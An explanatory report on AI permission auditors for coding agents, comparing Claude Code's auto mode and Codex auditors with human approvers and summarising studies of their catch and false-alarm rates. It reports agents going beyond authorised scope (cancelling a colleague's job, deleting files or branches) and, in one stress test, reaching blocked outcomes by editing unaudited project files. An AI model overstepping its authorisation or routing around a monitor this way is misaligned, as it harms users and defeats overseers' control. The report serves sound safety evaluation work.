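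OpenAI measured false alarms on a sample of requests that its employees had approved in March. The auditor approved 99.1% of them, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, or lower if employees had approved some requests they should have denied. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure the catch rate, so OpenAI used synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. The auditor denied 90.3% of these, but its catch rate on real dangerous actions may be different.

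At these rates, if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 9% of denials would be correct. False denials do less harm when Codex finds another way by itself, which it does more than half the time.

Anthropic makes the same argument for auto mode in Claude Code, whose two-stage filter had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and missed 17% of real overreaching actions. When the auditor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, so Anthropic says a false alarm leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. In the cost formula from the previous section, handling blocks this way keeps both the effort of examining a flag and the damage from a false alarm small, so a fairly strict auditor is worthwhile.

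### Are people better at approving actions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the auditor with people. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The auditor then judged the same commands.

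The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the auditor blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auditor blocked it | Auditor allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the auditor would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is very little more than the auditor would have stopped alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the auditor's catch rate stayed the same.

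This is strong evidence that a person clicking through a long series of requests is a poor auditor, but it probably exaggerates the difference in ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The dangerous commands were planted and obvious, which should have made them easy for the testers to catch too, but may have raised the auditor's catch rate above what it would be on real mistakes.

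The study gives no false-alarm rate for either side. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that the auditor doesn't block everything, but that figure was measured on an earlier version, using Anthropic employees' ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product, and nobody else seems to have repeated the experiment.

Anthropic also cites users' approval of 97% of Claude Code's requests as a sign of careless approval. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would approve even more if 99.9% of the requested actions are safe. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do push back when the question seems worth reading.

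Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and the comparison excludes sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

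For many users, the alternative to the auditor is no check at all. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. For these users, an auditor that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably worse than a person who reads every command carefully, and still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

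Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The least favourable results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at two universities. They tested auto mode on 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete old files or code branches, or restart services. The user's general aim was always clear, but the request was often vague about what the agent could act on. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague had a job with nearly the same name.

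The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the researchers' rules, 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
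| Deleting files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Total | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Overall, auto mode was no more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one, but it did clearly better than chance on job cancellations. The agent also completed slightly more tasks safely with auto mode (42 of 128) than without it (38 of 128).

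Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measured different things. The actions in Anthropic's test came from ordinary sessions in which the agent had accidentally gone too far. The stress test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and their names could differ by only one letter.

Some of the misses were actions that the auditor never saw. Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without an audit, on the grounds that programmers can review and undo such edits later. In the stress test, that folder also held the files that listed the jobs and stored objects. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited those files instead, which had the same effect. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) indicates that such edits still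 skip the auditor.

The auditor also did badly on the 160 actions it was shown, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. One likely reason is that Anthropic hides the results of the agent's commands from the auditor. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and picks one, the auditor can't see who owns that job. Anthropic accepted this limitation so that the results couldn't mislead the auditor.

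Auto mode mostly became stricter when the task involved live systems instead of test systems. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

The exact percentages depend heavily on one task and on how actions were counted and labeled. Deleting files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without that task the miss rate would be 64%. When the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, each retry could count as another false alarm. The answer key was also strict. Some requests mentioned only "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, and the key counted a colleague's job in that range as forbidden, though a reasonable person might have read the request differently. A Claude model applied the key, and a human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50 actions.

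A newer test suggests that vague permission is a large part of the problem and that it affects other companies' auditors too. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) examined the auditors in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Given the users' original requests, the auditors approved 54% to 93% of the actions the user had not authorised. Adding rules to the requests that spelled out what the agent was allowed to do cut miss rates on a set of 132 unauthorised actions from 67–92% to 8–26%, and also reduced false alarms.

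The rules therefore improved the auditors' performance and helped the agents even more. When the researchers reran the full tasks with the rules in place, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action, so the auditors had nothing to catch.

### Noisy auditors and clean reviews

Developers' accounts support OpenAI's concern that people bypass a noisy auditor. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 19% of the developers surveyed said that poor AI comments frustrated the people whose code was being reviewed, and 11% had scaled back AI review to avoid annoying colleagues. Others kept the AI's comments private until a person had checked them.

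People also find ways around a check that interrupts them too often. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own Codex users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. For those commands, the catch rate of human approval is close to zero, even if the same users would read each request carefully when asked.

The opposite problem is that people trust an auditor too much when it finds nothing. When Anthropic's reviewer finds nothing, it marks the pull request as having no issues detected, according to the company's documentation, *Code Review*. Suppose 10% of pull requests contain a serious bug, and the auditor has a catch rate of 72%, about the best in Yang and colleagues' test, and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A clean review then lowers the chance of a serious bug from 10% to about 3%. A team that merges 1,000 pull requests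 with clean reviews would still let in about 33 that contain a serious bug.

Trębacz said in the November 2025 talk that people at OpenAI were starting to rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe, though missed problems did not yet seem common. In the *Level Up!* survey, 46% of developers worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. The developers surveyed had found useful ways to deal with the other main problems, such as imprecise and badly presented comments, but not with shallower reviews.

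In many projects, people may not be reviewing AI-written code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and about 23% had been reviewed only by agents. People left a recorded review on only about 16%, though they may have read some of the others without commenting.

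*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% worked at organisations that rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote, which tends to be the least useful kind of audit. Only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey.

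Yang and colleagues' results show that more bugs could be missed if people stopped reviewing code. Adding the bugs that human reviewers had originally caught raised the best auditor's total from 71.9% to 82.1%. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the auditors were better at finding severe bugs.

However, those people had reviewed the code without seeing an AI's comments, and the comments might have changed how they searched. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which experienced developers received reviews written by a model. The reviews drew their attention to different parts of the code, and they found more minor problems, but they did not find more of the serious ones, finish sooner or feel more confident in their conclusions.
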